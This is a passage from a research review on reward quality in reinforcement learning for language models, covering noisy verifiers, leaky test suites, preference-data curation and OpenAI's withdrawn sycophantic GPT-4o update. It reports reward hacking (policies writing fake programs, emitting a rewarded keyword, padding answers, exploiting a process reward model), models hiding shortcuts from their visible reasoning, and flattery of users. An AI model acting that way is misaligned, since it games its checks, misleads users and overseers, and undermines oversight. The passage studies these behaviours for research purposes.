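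The prediction also depends on a stable recipe. Khatri and colleagues started from a simpler recipe that broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe broke down after about 6,000.

Follow-up work has found that the ceiling is hard to estimate early in a run. Cheng and colleagues fitted two runs with the same formula and with a straight line, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then continued the runs to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code leveled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics benchmarks and for averages over several benchmarks, but much less reliable for coding and planning.

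*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise concludes that a developer can't reliably identify the ceiling without training until performance levels off. It also found that a model's pretraining loss predicted its score after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted its score beforehand. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that some reinforcement learning environments have no scaling laws.

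A reward signal can be noisy even when its average is predictable, because each point in the fit of Khatri and colleagues averages 16,000 answers. A predictable average also does not show that the signal is correct. The formula describes how often a checker accepts the policy's answers, and that rate could follow an equally smooth curve if the policy were gradually learning to exploit the checker.

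### Lines to plot together

Most of these problems become visible when a developer compares two lines that ought to move together.

| Plot together | What a difference can reveal |
|---|---|
| Training reward and a more careful grader's score for the same rollouts | The policy is learning to exploit the training grader |
| Held-out score and results on outside benchmarks | The improvement is limited to the training tasks |
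| Success in one attempt and in many | The policy is losing ways to solve hard problems |
| Training reward and the share of groups with mixed results | Learning has stalled because the rewards no longer differ |
| Training reward, answer length and the share of answers cut off | The policy is padding its answers, or the run is about to become unstable |
| Token probabilities in the sampling and training programs | The software is distorting the update |
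| Shortcuts in the answers and mentions of them in the reasoning | The model is hiding a behavior instead of dropping it |

The KL divergence is most useful as the horizontal axis when plotting the two graders' scores. Readers can then compare two runs at the same distance from the reference model, as Gao and colleagues did when they measured overoptimization.

A plot shows when a behavior such as taking shortcuts became more common, but not why. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

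The more careful grader may be impractical to run at every step, but it can check samples. Suppose it checks 400 randomly chosen rollouts that the training grader accepted early in training, and another 400 accepted later. If the share of undeserved rewards rises from 10% to 20%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 percentage points, so the increase would be clear even if the training reward had risen smoothly throughout.

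## How far the quality of feedback decides the result

PyTorch's primer argues that the accuracy of the reward limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. The argument has three premises:

1. Training strengthens whatever the grader rewards.
2. Some reward errors do not average out.
3. More compute cannot supply what the reward leaves out.

The first follows from the policy gradient, which makes an answer more probable if it scores above its group's average. Egashira and colleagues confirmed the second when their policies learned to write fake Python programs instead of doing sums. The third applies to anything the grader doesn't check, such as a false claim that no rubric mentions. For random errors, though, the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that longer training can compensate for them.

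A real grader's errors may be too rare or too hard to exploit to matter much, so we can't tell from the premises how much improving the feedback would help. To measure this, researchers have to change the feedback while keeping the model, the prompts and the number of training steps the same.

### Repairing an answer checker

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TinyV* that 38.5% of the mathematics answers rejected by a rule-based checker were right. They counted an answer as right only if two language models agreed it was, and a manual check of 200 such answers found one mistake. During training, the same checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts. Early on, it found no right rollout for half of the prompts, although only about 35% of prompts had none. The policy had solved the remaining 15% of prompts at least once but learned nothing from them.

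Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck the rejected answers. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with and without this second check. They chose 5,000 training questions on which the original checker had made mistakes, so the second check was more likely to help than it would be on ordinary questions.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, original checker | Qwen2.5-7B, repaired | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, original checker | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, repaired |
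|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The average rose by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points. The real gains on those three may be larger, because the original checker graded them and could have rejected correct answers there too.

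Policies can also learn to keep their correct answers from being rejected. Gupta and Joshi mention some that learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for.

Xu and colleagues also trained both models on 5,000 questions with simple answers, which the original checker can grade easily. The resulting policies averaged 49.2 and 56.6, slightly below those trained on hard-to-check questions with the same checker. The two sets of questions may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a clean reward doesn't make up for leaving out part of the goal.

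Even a much more accurate checker may improve the policy only slightly. *xVerify* (2025) reports that its smallest checker, with half a billion parameters, beat every other method tested except GPT-4o, and that its larger ones beat GPT-4o too. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using xVerify instead of Math-Verify as the training reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points. Math-Verify already accepts most right answers in mathematics and very few wrong ones, so a better checker has few errors left to remove.

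### Replacing leaky tests

A weak test suite could do more damage because it rewards wrong programs. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* with a preregistered experiment, fixing the main comparisons before collecting the data.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. In one version, a program had to pass the task's original tests, about three on average. In the other, it had to pass about 105 automatically generated tests instead. Zhang ran each version with five random seeds and used the larger suite to score the trained models on new tasks.

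The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points. But on the new tasks, the policy trained with the larger suite was only 0.2 points ahead. The 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. The gap also stayed below the limit in two other model families.

These errors don't average out, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. But of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite, only about 48% were actually wrong. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, and they did not become more common during training. The policy may have had no general trick to learn, since a program that wrongly passes one task's tests usually earns no reward on another. In the experiment of Egashira and colleagues, by contrast, the word "python" earned a reward on every problem.

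The result comes from small models, short programs and a short training run. A stronger model might find more general ways to pass weak tests. Repairs can also matter more when a larger share of the reward is wrong, as with the database queries that Zhu and Kang corrected.

Developers can find the weakest test suites before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. This count predicted fairly well which tasks would later give undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removes about half of the undeserved reward.

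### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the rewards without changing the verifier. For an observed reward r of 0 or 1, the corrected reward is:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-\rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers (ρ⁺) and rejects 20% of right ones (ρ⁻), the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a fail. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0. If both error rates are 40%, the corrected rewards are 3 and −2. The averages are still correct, but individual rewards vary much more.

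In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with two reward models as verifiers. They set aside 20% of the training problems to estimate the error rates and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of these wrong answers and rejected 39% of the right ones. The correction raised the accuracy of a Llama model trained with this reward model from 52.5% to 59.2%. The other mathematics runs gained 2.3 to 4.5 points. In programming, where the verifier accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 0.1 and 1.5 points.

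These runs used Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the group's average removes ρ⁺ from the formula, so the correction only divides every advantage by Youden's J. For AceMath, J is about 0.59, so every advantage becomes 1.7 times as large. A developer could get the same objective by multiplying the learning rate by 1.7 and reducing the weight of the KL penalty by 41%. The correction therefore gives the policy no new information about which answers are right. Its benefit may come from giving the reward more weight relative to the KL penalty.

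Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the correction. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have. This version improved accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points with the same two reward models.

Cai and colleagues proposed a similar correction and an alternative in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). The alternative needs only the rate of wrong rejections, which they estimate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, it raised performance from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers added wrong rejections that depended on an answer's format. With real verifiers, the two corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points.

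Both papers assume that errors depend only on whether an answer is right. The method also needs error-rate estimates that hold for the policy's own answers, but answers with altered numbers may be easier to reject than a policy's natural mistakes. Zhu and Kang gave the alternative correction the true error rates, but it still failed when the wrong labels matched the model's own mistakes. J can be negative on particular questions without this showing in the average error rate. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

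*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids estimating error rates by training only on answers that the verifier rejects. This suits a verifier whose rejections are reliable but whose acceptances are not, so it would work better with a test suite that has gaps than with a rule-based mathematics checker, which often rejects right answers. The drawback is that the policy is trained on what to avoid but not on what to write instead.

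### Using more compute

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more rollouts can make up for a noisy verifier. It trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K, with artificial errors that made the verifier accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. The accuracy gap between training with a noisy verifier and training with a clean one remained even with many more rollouts per prompt.

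This doesn't refute the prediction that longer training catches up, because more rollouts reduce only the scatter. They don't restore the part of the average update that random errors remove.

Developers can also use compute or labels to check some answers more carefully. Gupta and Joshi describe several such experiments:

- In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, using a perfect checker on every tenth step turned a plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, and the policy still kept producing the rewarded keyword.
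- In majority-vote training, buying correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.
- Requiring a Lean proof of the majority answer worked almost as well as training on correct answers, with average scores of 35.40 and 35.56 for one model.

A small amount of reliable feedback can therefore go a long way, provided it covers the cases where the ordinary reward misleads the policy.

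### Curating preference data

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers strong evidence that the quality of data on human preferences matters more than the quantity. The researchers collected 40 million comparisons from public datasets. People checked a small share, and language models labeled more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The researchers then trained a reward model on the results, found pairs similar to those it got wrong, and repeated the process eight times. Finally, they used reward models and language models to filter the remaining data.

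In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs barely improved the reward model. After the eight rounds, a model trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 on reward-model benchmarks. A model trained on curated data averaged 79.0, and the average rose to 83.0 when the researchers also reversed the labels that the process had marked as backwards. With data curated without any human labels, the average was only 74.2. People later checked a sample of the reversed labels and agreed with 92% of them.

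Human labels were much more useful when the annotators had help:

| Data used for the reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting data | 71.0 |
| Plus pairs judged from the conversation and answers alone | 71.4 |
| Plus pairs judged with notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Plus pairs judged with those notes, search engines and other tools | 74.2 |

Liu and colleagues used a different set of pairs for each method, and the sets themselves differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first kind of human label may have added nothing. An annotator who can look up drug interactions is less likely to reward a confident but dangerous answer to a question about ibuprofen.

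They also used several reward models to train policies. The first column below averages seven reward-model benchmarks, and the other columns average four tests of the finished policies.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised fine-tuning only) | | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Earlier Skywork, Gemma 27B | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
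| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen 4B | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Here, better feedback produced better policies. Replacing the earlier Llama reward model with the new one added 9.3 points for one policy and 6.4 for the other. The average over seven benchmarks also ranked the reward models in the right order, while the original RewardBench alone wrongly put the Gemma model ahead of the smaller Qwen model. But the comparison covers only four reward models, and some differ in more than their training data.

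The relevance of preference data can matter more than its size. Shen and colleagues found that a reward model trained on 10,000 pairs from a safety dataset could outperform one trained on 140,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They compared the models on RewardBench and did not train policies.

Filtering by agreement can also change what a reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on pairs with different levels of agreement, then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of summaries. The scores of the model trained on high-agreement pairs matched the ratings of factual accuracy more closely than those of the model trained on mixed pairs (a rank correlation of 0.75, compared with 0.35), but matched the ratings of organization less closely (0.35, compared with 0.54). People may find it easier to agree about a factual mistake than about organization, so keeping only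 unanimous pairs could remove many of the examples that teach a model what good organization is.

A developer can also pay several people to judge each pair. If 72% agreement means that each annotator is independently right 83% of the time, a majority of three is right about 92% of the time, which raises J for the labels from 0.66 to 0.85. If the value of a label grows with the square of J, as it roughly does for rollouts at a 50% pass rate, three votes on one pair are worth about 1.6 times as much as a single vote, compared with three times as much for one vote on each of three pairs. Extra votes therefore make more sense for a test set, or when the developer wants to know whether people's tastes differ.

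### Learning from two weak answers

A model can learn from a comparison even when both answers are weak. Imitating a weak answer can make the model worse, but in preference training it learns from the difference between the two answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) calls this delta learning.

The first experiment to show this used a simple goal, the number of bold section headings in an answer. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model initially wrote 5.9 headings on average. After training to imitate answers with three headings, it wrote 4.4. When DPO instead trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two, it wrote 81.1. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

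The same approach also improved general quality, though the gains were smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 63.9 across eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own answers over those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised the average to 64.3, while reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7.

Geng and colleagues then simplified the preference data used for Tulu 3, which relied on large models to write answers and GPT-4o to grade them. They used answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the preferred responses and answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rejected ones. No one graded the pairs, so some labels must have been wrong. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model still matched Tulu 3 on a set of 11 benchmarks.

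This weakens the claim that a model can't surpass the answers it learns from, but the winning answer still has to be better than the losing one on average, and it can't be much worse than what the model already writes. The headings experiment shows another limit. Preferring three headings to two doesn't set a maximum number of headings, and by the end of training the model was turning almost every word into a heading.

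### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company blamed a combination of changes that had each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

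OpenAI said it released the update because of gaps in its evaluations. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the positive results.

More thumbs-up data would not have solved this, because it would only have measured users' immediate reactions more precisely. The user trial had a similar weakness. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model can do well in both training and the trial.

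OpenAI's explanation does not show how much each change contributed. A controlled test would repeat the training without the thumbs-up reward and keep everything else the same.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One possible explanation is that verifiable tasks have less noisy rewards. A program that checks mathematics or code can grade millions of answers with few errors, while judgments of an essay are slower and less consistent.

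But developers can also create new practice problems more easily when a program can check the answers, so models may get more training on such tasks. Progress on these tasks is easier to measure too. For many open-ended tasks, people disagree about what a good result is, and even a perfectly consistent grader would not settle that disagreement.

Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the task fixed and changing only the grader. Plesner and colleagues did this for short programs. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge did almost as well as one trained with real tests, but a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge did much worse. Grader quality can therefore explain part of such a gap, though the result may not carry over to tasks that are hard for any judge.

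### Which properties mattered

Average accuracy on a fixed set of answers was an unreliable measure of feedback quality. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that recognized 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones. They also report that a policy learned to exploit a process reward model that resisted deliberate attacks.

An inaccurate verifier can still help if the training program uses its verdicts carefully. In one study, only 25–39% of the answers that a verifier accepted were right. Using its verdicts to give some answers more weight in a majority vote improved results for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made results worse.

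Three properties mattered more. The grader had to be hard to exploit, rank the policy's own answers correctly and cover the whole goal. Developers can improve each of these, often at low cost:

| Change | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recheck rejected mathematics answers with a specialized 1.5-billion-parameter model | 6% more training time | 2.6 to 2.8 points |
| Recheck them with a general-purpose model of the same size | 25.7% more training time | 2.3 points |
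| Estimate a reward model's error rates | About 1,500 labeled problems | 2.3 to 6.7 points in mathematics |
| Repair weak test suites with a model, running every new test | $3.60 for 11 tasks | 9 tasks repaired |
| Have people check comparisons | $0.10 to $0.70 per pair | Up to 3.2 points on reward-model benchmarks in one round |
| Pair answers from two small models | About 6% of the compute for generating data, and no GPT-4o grading (about $10,000) | Matched Tulu 3 |

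The results come from different tasks, so the points are not directly comparable. Human checking also takes time and money. Liu and colleagues spent about nine months on it with fewer than 20 annotators. They estimate that a careful project with a $50,000 budget could produce a reward model with 8 billion parameters that matches the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion.

Researchers disagree about what to improve first. Gupta and Joshi note that Plesner and colleagues recommend avoiding undeserved rewards, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximizing J. The better choice depends partly on how often the policy succeeds. Avoiding undeserved rewards should come first on hard prompts, where they do far more harm than wrong rejections. J is a good guide when the pass rate is near 50%. If the policy can learn to cause the errors, measuring precision or J before training is not enough.
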